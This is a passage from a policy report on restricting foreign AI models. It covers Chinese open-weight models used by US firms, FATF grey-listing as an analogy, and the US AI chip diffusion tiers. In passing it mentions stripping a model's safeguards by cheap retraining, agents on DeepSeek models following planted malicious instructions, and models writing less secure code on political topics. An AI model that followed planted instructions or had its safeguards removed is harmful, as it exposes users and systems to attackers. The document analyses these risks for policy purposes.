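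Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, has since told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It has made no decision and set no date, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

### Where a check could still act

No customs officer could have stopped K2.5 at the American border, but American authorities could have intervened at several later points.

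The first is the repository. The United States could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove named models, but people could still download them from foreign sites or share them directly. The platform could look for re-uploaded copies by their "hashes", short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives the file a different hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss every fine-tuned version. Comparing weights can reveal that two models are closely related, but the inspector needs both sets, and companies such as Anysphere keep their weights secret.

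Cloud hosts are a better place to check, at least for the largest models. If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up half a byte, a common compressed format, the weights occupy

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

An Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI, holds 141 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least ten of them just to store its weights. Most companies would rent that hardware. The government could require American hosts to refuse certain models or test them first, and in Composer 2's case it could have required this of Fireworks. But a model with 4 billion parameters takes up only 2 gigabytes in the same format and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a rule for hosts wouldn't stop people from using it.

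Governments could also use their position as buyers to refuse software containing certain models and require suppliers to list every model in their products. The House report recommends such a list, an "AI bill of materials". Like the import ban in the IAIO proposal, it would rely on suppliers' own declarations, although the discovery of Composer 2's origin suggests that outsiders can sometimes detect false declarations.

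Liability works differently because the authorities don't have to find the model beforehand. If a company must pay for the harm its product causes, it has a reason to check the model inside it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to firms that deploy modified models. Liability has little effect on people who use a model to commit crimes, since they are hard to find and often not worth suing.

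The EU AI Act also has a gap here. A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, as Gomes explains. Anysphere did most of Composer 2's training itself, so it would probably take on those duties. Someone who spends $4,400 removing a model's safeguards probably would not, even though that change is far more dangerous.

All these checks would be cheaper to introduce before companies come to depend on the models. The committees compare Chinese AI to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's account suggests AI models would be easier to remove. It told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

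### The American debate

In 2025, the Trump administration considered four ways to limit the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a licence.
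- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

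Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped all four. The Entity List idea came back in 2026, when an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan reported that June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

It is also unclear how much a listing would have achieved. The list mainly restricts what American firms send to a listed company, although a source told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Zhipu is already on the list, yet anyone can download the weights of its models. A listing might still deter American hosts that, like Fireworks, have a commercial agreement with the developer.

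Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions in July 2026. It matched the best American models in several areas, and the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. On 24 July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said it "seems certain" that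 the administration would list some Chinese companies.

That same day Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies published a letter defending access to downloadable models. Nearly 200 start-ups also opposed broad restrictions, arguing that these would raise their costs and strengthen the big sellers of closed models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those sellers, had pushed for limits on their Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. Both camps had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that his company opposed a blanket ban and wanted controls based on what a model can do, as reported in TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

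The administration retreated. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it turned to making American open models more competitive, and its voluntary AI framework for reviewing closed models before release states that it does not restrict open models already released.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and recommended ways to reduce the effects of distillation (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had still not put any developer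 on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

The Treasury and the White House science office have since discussed a milder measure, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne on 20 November. This resembles the EU rule that ticket sellers must name the airline operating each flight. The American measure would have covered Airbnb's assistant, but it could fail when companies don't know that the software they buy contains a Chinese model.

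The House committees went further the same day. Their 12 recommendations included barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A separate bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using such models without special approval, according to MeriTalk. As of late November, the United States had no general restriction on private companies' use of Chinese models.

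### Does the danger have to enter the country?

Suppose the United States had banned K3 and every American company had obeyed. There is a deeper argument that the ban would still have left much of the danger in place:

1. An unsafe airliner endangers a country mainly by flying there, so refusing it entry removes most of the danger.
2. People can do some of the worst things with an AI model without bringing it into the country they harm. They can break into a hospital's computers from abroad, or use the model to help make a biological weapon whose effects spread across borders.
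3. Anyone planning this can get the weights somewhere else and will ignore a ban.
4. A ban therefore takes the model away from law-abiding users and leaves it with attackers.

Recent attacks in South Korea support the second premise. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. South Korea had made DeepSeek change its app the year before, but the attacker didn't need the app, and no Korean bank had to install the model to become a target. The case shows that an import ban can fail to stop such an attack. It is less clear how much the model contributed, because a skilled attacker might have succeeded without AI.

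The premise also depends on how capable open models are. In July, British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at cyberattacks than other frontier models. But in September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer said its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. If the gap between closed and open models is only a few months, dangerous abilities soon reach people whom no provider can monitor or cut off.

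The conclusion is too strong for dangers that come from using the model itself. NIST found that AI agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Some Chinese models also wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to independent researchers cited in the House report. A company that doesn't use these models avoids both problems.

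How much a ban helps depends on the mix of these dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that domestic companies' use of a model causes 25 per cent of its expected harm, and that a ban would stop 80 per cent of that use. The ban would prevent 0.25 × 0.80 = 20 per cent of the harm. Even a perfectly enforced ban would prevent only 25 per cent.

### What a ban could still achieve

A ban would put much less financial pressure to improve safety on the developer of a free model than on an airline, since companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were paying Chinese developers nothing. The House report says that state funds and subsidised compute also help these developers bear heavy losses, which would weaken the pressure further.

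Revenue may become more important because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a ban could cut off the income from those agreements. But a developer that earns money from licences abroad may also have more reason to satisfy foreign regulators even without a ban.

Protecting domestic users is a better reason for a ban. Many of them can't test a model for hidden faults, and a ban could keep a badly secured model out of power stations and hospitals. But this supports limits on particular uses more than a general ban, because a model that would be unacceptable in a power station may be harmless for summarising customer complaints.

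A ban can also set a standard, but only if a developer knows what it must do to have the ban lifted. The American proposals rested on several complaints, including distillation, poor security and Chinese influence. A developer could improve its security, but it could not change its nationality. Amodei's proposal, which would require stronger evaluations for models capable of serious harm, comes closer to a standard that developers from any country could meet.

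### Could restrictions reduce safety?

Gomes argues that if a country restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, some users will turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where its authorities see less of what they do. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also points to the smuggling of AI chips after the United States restricted their export.

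This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't measure what happened after any country banned open-weight models. An employee can switch to a forbidden chatbot in seconds, but Airbnb could hardly hide from its lawyers and auditors which model handles 80,000 conversations a day. Large companies would probably obey a ban. Individuals and small firms running small models on their own machines would be much harder to supervise, and nobody knows how many would keep using banned models.

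Restrictions could also weaken a country's defences. Nvidia and other companies argued in July that open models help people protect computer systems. A bank that expects criminals to use Zhipu's model may want to test its own network with the model first. A blanket ban would forbid that test without affecting the criminals. An exemption for security testing would solve most of the problem.

Gomes prefers to put controls in the hardware. Chips could record and prove what they were running, and data centres could limit large jobs that lacked such proof. He accepts that older chips without these features would be a problem, and that it would be hard to check enough machines and to protect civil liberties. Small models on ordinary laptops would be particularly hard to cover.

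The developer's own government is usually best placed to act before a dangerous model spreads, because it can require tests before the weights are public. Other countries can slow the developer's work. American limits on computing power, for example, may delay the next models from Zhipu and Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, for its own reasons. If such restrictions stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights, they would keep those models from foreign attackers far more effectively than an American import ban, but they would not affect the copies of K3 already downloaded.

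## What do the financial grey and black lists show?

Money, like AI, crosses borders as data, so customs officers can't stop it. Governments have still found a way to penalise countries that police money badly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. FATF has no treaty behind it and can't fine anybody, but most listed countries lose foreign money because private banks react to the lists.

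### How a country gets on and off the lists

FATF judges countries against 40 Recommendations, such as making banks check who their customers are. Its network has more than 200 jurisdictions and observers (FATF, 2026). Experts from other governments carry out the evaluations. The cycle takes six years under the procedures adopted for the current round (FATF, 2022).

The evaluators rate a country's laws and its results separately. They compare its rules and institutions with each Recommendation. For results, they rate the country from low to high on eleven "immediate outcomes", such as whether supervisors correct faults at banks and whether courts convict launderers. Separate ratings prevent good manuals from offsetting poor inspections, as they can in ICAO's single audit score. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* makes the country responsible for demonstrating that its action is effective.

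The next steps depend on the ratings. FATF set them out before the current round began and has since amended its procedures, so some of the numbers below may have changed.

1. FATF refers a country for review if its ratings are bad enough. Failing or only partly meeting 15 of the 40 Recommendations is enough, as is a low rating on six of the eleven outcomes.
2. The country gets about a year to correct its main faults. FATF usually spares countries with less than $5 billion in financial assets from active review.
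3. If serious faults remain, FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines and asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the government commits, the country goes on the grey list.
4. The country reports its progress, usually at every second FATF plenary. There are three plenaries a year.
5. If the government won't commit, or does too little, FATF can ask all countries to make their banks check business with that country more closely. If that fails too, FATF can call for countermeasures, such as closing the country's bank branches abroad. Countries at either stage are on the blacklist.
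6. When the country has completed its plan, a team of at least five people visits, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF then takes the country off the list.

A member can also nominate a country for review between evaluations. FATF grey-listed Pakistan in 2018 after a request from the United States and kept it on the list until October 2022.

The grey list is for countries that have agreed to cooperate. The EU's Air Safety List has no such category, since a country's airlines are banned or restricted even while its regulator is working hard on reforms.

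### The current lists

FATF's blacklist consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, explains that FATF wants countermeasures against North Korea and Iran but only closer checks on business with Myanmar.

In June 2026, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories on the grey list. FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco in October, which left 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless the country made tangible improvements by the next plenary.

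The four countries that left in October had spent two to four years on the list, much less than Kyrgyzstan's twenty years on the EU's aviation list. One likely reason is that almost every country needs foreign payments, while few depend on their own airlines flying to Europe. But these four are countries that managed to get off the list, and others have not. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed all their deadlines, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026).

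The blacklist has had less effect on its members. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, and Finanssivalvonta notes that North Korea has increased its connections to the international financial system. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions, so they had less foreign business to lose.

### How banks enforce the lists

Most banks can't send money everywhere by themselves. A Kenyan bank that wants to pay a supplier in dollars typically uses an account at a large American bank, called its correspondent bank. The American bank makes the payment, and its regulators can punish it if the money turns out to be linked to crime.

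When FATF changes its lists, national regulators tell their banks. In an October notice, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The American bank may then ask the Kenyan bank more questions about each payment, charge it more or close its account.

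The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement". According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) for the Inter-American Development Bank, Morse argues that banks enforce FATF's standards in practice because they want to limit their own costs and legal risks. This avoids the free-rider problem that worried the designers of the International AI Organization, because a bank that drops a risky customer is protecting itself.

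The drawback is that banks decide which accounts to keep based on profit. If a small account earns less than the extra checks would cost, closing it makes sense even when the customer is honest. If a bank makes the same calculation for every account from one country, it may leave the country altogether. Banks call this "de-risking". FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it says its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers or disrupting humanitarian aid and the money that migrants send home.

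It is hard to tell how often grey-listing makes banks leave. International financial bodies have documented a decline in correspondent banking relationships since 2015, but general compliance costs, rather than the lists, could explain much of it. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite research by De Koker and colleagues that links grey-listing to less official aid and development lending. If the link is causal, a list meant to stop criminal money can also reduce funding for schools and clinics.

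### How much money do grey-listed countries lose?

Early studies mostly found that grey-listing had little effect, while more recent ones found substantial losses. Kida and Paetzold (2021) reviewed earlier work by Kudrle, Balakina et al., Collin et al., and Morse before making their own estimate in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper.

| Study | Data | Estimated effect on money coming in |
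|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | Bank flows in 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Yearly bank flows in 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No significant effect |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly numbers of payments on the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received |
| Morse (2019) | Bank flows in 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down about 15–16% |
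| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows in 81 countries, 2000–2017 | Inflows down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital-flow and currency data | Inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The percentages in the middle rows are shares of payments or bank flows, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of GDP. The last two rows are roughly comparable, because Kida and Paetzold also divided each quarter's flows by that quarter's GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, their estimate is a loss of $760 million a quarter around the time of listing, compared with $130 million to $260 million in the newer study.

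To separate the effect of a listing from other influences on capital flows, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, including exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and combinations of these. They used lasso, a statistical technique that discards variables that add little, to select those that best predicted inflows and those that best predicted a listing. They then estimated the effect of the listing with an ordinary regression that held both sets constant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this effect ran from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent of GDP.

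This estimate is probably too high. It is larger than three-quarters of the quarterly falls in inflows that emerging and developing economies suffered during the global financial crisis, a large effect for a list that imposes no formal restrictions. It is also based on counting a country as grey-listed from three quarters before the announcement until three quarters after it, so other troubles in those months may have added to the figure. The estimate falls to 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side and rises to 8.2 per cent with four.

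The data also included few listings. Only 28 of the 81 countries had been grey-listed, and grey-listing accounted for about 0.7 per cent of the observations. In a check that raised this share to about 2 per cent, partly by generating artificial observations that resembled the real ones, the estimates stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent. That is only mildly reassuring, because artificial observations add no information about how investors would react to another real listing.

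Lagarda and Verastegui used related techniques to choose their controls, but they asked a narrower question: how much flows changed because of the formal listing itself, after banks and investors had already reacted to the bad evaluation. Part of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from what they measure rather than from a disagreement. The larger estimate includes some of the damage done by bad news before the listing, which Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude.

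They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This method can't separate the effect of the listing from that of anything else that happened to the country at the same time. But the result supports their main estimate, which seems more believable as a measure of the list's effect alone. Both estimates are averages, and in the newer study the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing countries and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital.

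The early studies may have missed the effect because several used yearly data, which can hide a short drop. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell sharply around the listing and then partly recovered. They also found a rise in unexplained transactions, which suggested that some of the money had moved to informal channels, but not enough to account for the whole fall.

A country that leaves the grey list recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. They suspect that correspondent relationships take longer to rebuild than to break. Under the formula for when reform is worthwhile, this partial recovery gives a country a stronger reason to stay off the list than to get off it.

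### Reforms for show

None of these studies shows that the lists reduce money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings concern financial pressure, not crime. Launderers hide what they do, so nobody has reliable figures for the amount of laundering before and after a listing.

A government under this pressure wants to satisfy FATF with as little effort as possible. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they bear economic costs without reforming much. For example, a country might pass a model law but never hire anyone to apply it.

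FATF rates outcomes partly to catch this, but countries can produce outcomes for show too. The action plans for Angola, Bolivia, Kenya and Nepal all include increasing investigations and prosecutions of money laundering. Police can meet such a target by opening many small cases against street traders without investigating a minister's bank account. Some of the plans guard against this by requiring cases that match the country's main risks, which is harder to fake but also harder for outsiders to judge in a two-day visit.

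If an action plan required more tests of AI models, an AI regulator could likewise comply by running hundreds of easy ones. A better plan would require examples of dangerous faults that the regulator had found and made a developer fix, although a country with careful developers might have few such examples.

### An AI grey list, worked through

Tavik, the invented company from the section on EU rules, can also show how an AI version might work. Its home country has no AI law. Suppose a group of governments sets up a body modelled on FATF to check four outcomes: that developers test dangerous models before release, protect their weights from theft, report serious incidents, and correct the faults that regulators find.

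The body's evaluators visit Tavik's country and find that it has no AI regulator. After a year little has changed, so the government agrees to an action plan and the country goes on the grey list. No other government bans Tavik's products, so the pressure has to come from the private firms Tavik depends on.

| Firm | What it would check | How it could respond | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
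| Cloud company | Who the customer is, how much compute it uses, and whether outsiders have tested its models | Charge more, demand test results or refuse large training jobs | Developers with their own data centres |
| Insurer | Past incidents, security and test results | Raise the premium or refuse to cover harm caused by the model | Developers that go without insurance |
| Lender | Whether the listing threatens the developer's income | Charge more interest or refuse the loan | Developers with state funding or rich owners |
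| App store | Whether a competent regulator or outside tester has examined the model | Delay or remove the app | Websites and apps that come preinstalled on phones |

Cloud companies are the closest match to correspondent banks. They serve customers in many countries, can see how much compute each one uses, and can cut a customer off immediately. Insurers might be better at judging risk, but developers will buy insurance only if the law makes them liable for harm or their customers demand it.

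Banks, though, act on FATF's lists mainly because their own regulators already fine them for handling criminal money, and none of these firms has that reason to act. A cloud company that rents chips to Tavik risks little if Tavik's model later helps someone hack into a hospital's computers. A warning alone can have little effect. Apple and Google kept offering DeepSeek in their German app stores despite the Berlin regulator's notice. Governments would therefore have to require these firms to check their customers, and penalize those that don't, before a grey list could do much.

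Even then, the firms might put pressure on the wrong customers. A cloud company would keep a customer from the listed country as long as

M > K + q × F

where M is the profit from the customer, K is the cost of the extra checks, q is the chance that serving the customer leads to a fine, and F is the size of the fine. In this invented example the fine is $20 million, and the other figures are for one year.

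| Customer | Profit (M) | Checks (K) | Chance of a fine (q) | Expected fine (q × F) | Does the cloud company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maker of hospital software | $50,000 | $80,000 | 0.01% | $2,000 | No |
| Tavik | $5 million | $400,000 | 5% | $1 million | Yes |

The cloud company drops its harmless customer but would keep Tavik, the dangerous one, unless the fine were above $92 million. This is the AI version of de-risking, and it would hurt small firms in the listed country most.

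An exemption for customers that rent little compute would allow the cloud company to keep the hospital software maker without extra checks. But it would also let through dangerous small jobs, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

### Models that need no intermediary

FATF's lists work because most cross-border payments need a bank. A hosted AI service similarly needs running servers for as long as people use it. But a person who downloads an open-weight model needs an intermediary at most once, and can then run the model for years without one.

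The closest financial equivalent to published model weights is cash, along with the informal dealers who move money outside the banks. FATF tries to reach these too, and Nepal's action plan requires the country to find and punish illegal money-transfer businesses. But unlike cash, a model's weights can be shared without giving them up. If Tavik published its weights, an AI grey list could make its next model more expensive to train but could not affect the copies already in circulation.

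A grey list would also have little effect on a developer that does not depend on foreign firms. A Chinese developer with state funds and subsidised compute, for example, would not need an American cloud company or a London insurer.

### Who would be on the list?

FATF's two lists together name 21 countries and territories, a small enough share of its network that a bank can single them out. An AI list might initially include almost every country. If the standard required binding rules in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined, nineteen of their twenty "middle powers" would be listed, and a cloud company could hardly treat all of them as unusual risks.

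The AI body could begin with a lower standard, such as having a regulator that can demand test results. It could also set a size threshold, as FATF does at $5 billion, and review only countries that host leading developers or very large data centres. That would spare most poor countries, but the list would then consist largely of powerful states, especially the United States and China. Many of the largest cloud companies are American, so if the United States were listed, they would be expected to distrust their home market.

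FATF is also slow to list countries. In 2026 it added four countries to the grey list, 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports. That delay is tolerable for money laundering, where the main methods change fairly slowly. But in AI, an open-weight model came close to the hacking ability of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview after about five months. An AI body that followed FATF's timetable would often list countries for how they handled models that developers had already replaced. It would probably need to review countries straight after serious incidents, much as FATF members can nominate a country between evaluations.

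## What happened when the United States sorted countries into tiers for AI chips?

Governments can control advanced AI chips more easily than money or models, because chips have to be made in a factory and shipped. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups with different rights to buy the chips. The rule is the closest any government has come to rating countries for AI. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it introduced narrower limits, aimed at China and at five countries through which it thinks chips may reach China.

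### The three tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then made exceptions. Analysts called the resulting groups of countries tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. Companies based there could generally buy as many chips as they liked without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model.

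The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The United States already refused them nearly all advanced chips, and the rule didn't change that.

Every other country was in the middle tier and got a fixed cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen.

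The bureau gave two criteria for the top tier. First, a country's government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted to buyers the United States wants to exclude. Second, the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

The United States put Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the middle tier, even though they are NATO members that strongly support American security policy. CSIS could only infer that the United States also wanted partners whose export controls worked like its own. The FAA's checklist gives a foreign regulator a much clearer idea of what it has to fix.

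### Malaysia's share, worked through

The rule measured computing power in "total processing performance" (TPP), which adds up the capacity of all the chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when the bureau wrote the rule, counts for about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could have 790 million TPP installed by the end of 2027, which is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

CSIS puts their price at roughly $1.25 billion. The cap was the same for every country, so India could buy no more than Luxembourg.

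CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it projected that Malaysia's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that built for Nvidia's most advanced chips. If that half is 1,750 megawatts and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, Malaysia could have run about 1.25 million H100s. The table compares this with what the rule allowed.

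| Route | TPP allowed by the end of 2027 | Equivalent in H100s | Power needed | Share of the 1,750 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | 790 million | 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 4% |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 8% |
| One approved company | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 448 megawatts | 26% |

Malaysia's government could have as much as doubled its cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests.

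A company could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a much larger allowance of its own, and four American departments would examine the application. The company had to meet requirements for the security of its data, staff and suppliers, and disclose its dealings with governments and military bodies in bottom-tier countries. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an approved company got an allowance in each country, separate from the country's cap. The allowance rose every quarter until 2027, and the bureau set it to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. Four approved companies could have filled all the AI capacity that Malaysia was planning.

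American companies and others from the top tier could get a single approval for their data centres around the world. Each could put up to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one country outside the top tier, and up to 25 per cent in all such countries together. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. CSIS thought that Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably exceed the 7 per cent limit.

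Small buyers were largely exempt from these rules. They could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards their country's cap, although the seller had to notify the bureau.

The caps were therefore looser than they looked, and most of the reward for better security went to firms. A government's promises could secure at most 50,000 more H100s, while the approval of a single company allowed 320,000. In this respect, the rule was closer to EASA's authorisations for individual airlines than to the FAA's country ratings.

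But approval would have taken time, and CSIS argues that data-centre owners couldn't afford to wait, because they borrow heavily to build and need paying customers soon afterwards. Many would have leased their buildings to American companies that already had approval, so American companies would have controlled more of the middle tier's computing power.

CSIS also warned that the country cap would shrink to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That is slightly misleading, because each GB300 is much more powerful and the total computing power allowed would have stayed the same. The real problem was that this total was fixed until the end of 2027, while companies in the top tier could keep buying.

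### The limits on closed models

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could send these weights to countries in the bottom tier. In the rest of the world, only companies based in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres with strict security, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

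This restricted where the weights could be kept, but the bureau placed no new limits on access to the model through apps or programming interfaces. A bank in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could still have used the most advanced American model as a hosted service.

Open-weight models were exempt, in line with the bureau's general practice. A company that wanted to store a closed model's weights in Malaysia had to be from an eligible country and meet American security standards, but it needed no permission to publish the same weights for everyone, including people in China.

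CSIS thought this might encourage middle-tier countries to develop open models, but it also pointed out that few of them had enough chips to train a model above the threshold, so most would have had to rent them. A company that rented out chips could not know in advance whether its customer would keep a promise to publish the weights, so it might have refused the job to avoid breaking the law.

### What the tiers measured

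The tiers had almost nothing to do with how well a country regulates AI. All 27 EU members apply the same AI Act, and the same AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all of them, yet ten were in the top tier and 17 in the middle. Brazil was also in the middle tier, although Brazil and the EU together account for more than half of the binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Britain was in the top tier, although its AI Security Institute can't order a company to change its model.

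The rule did require companies to protect their model weights from theft, which a safety rating would probably also cover. But the concern was that a thief might pass the model to China. A data centre could have met every security requirement while hosting a model that helped its customers plan cyberattacks.

The bureau also said that the rule was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. That aim is different from safety and leads to different rules. If the FAA had the same aim, it would keep the fleets of well-run foreign airlines smaller than American ones.

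### Objections and withdrawal

By May 2025 industry and American partners and allies were protesting against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). CSIS had predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitterly slighted. It expected richer middle-tier countries, such as India and the Gulf states, to accept the rule in public while looking for ways to depend less on American technology. But the rule made it easier for middle-tier buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, to buy some.

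In April, seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese products, as Jenner & Block reports. The next month the bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation. It told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

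The bureau had published three years of allowances to give companies some predictability, but they lasted four months. Even specialists at CSIS had wrongly thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand the rule, because it suited a tough policy on China and was useful in negotiations.

No company ever had to comply with the caps, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling or driven countries to Chinese suppliers. There is also no evidence on whether the chance to earn a higher cap would have influenced governments. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the official list of countries that had earned one was still empty in July 2025, but by then governments had little reason to seek a higher cap.

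### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

The bureau stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in 2025 but left it in the regulations until November 2026, which confused exporters. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer was in another country. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When the bureau said it wouldn't enforce the new requirement, exporters began to ask whether the old one still applied.

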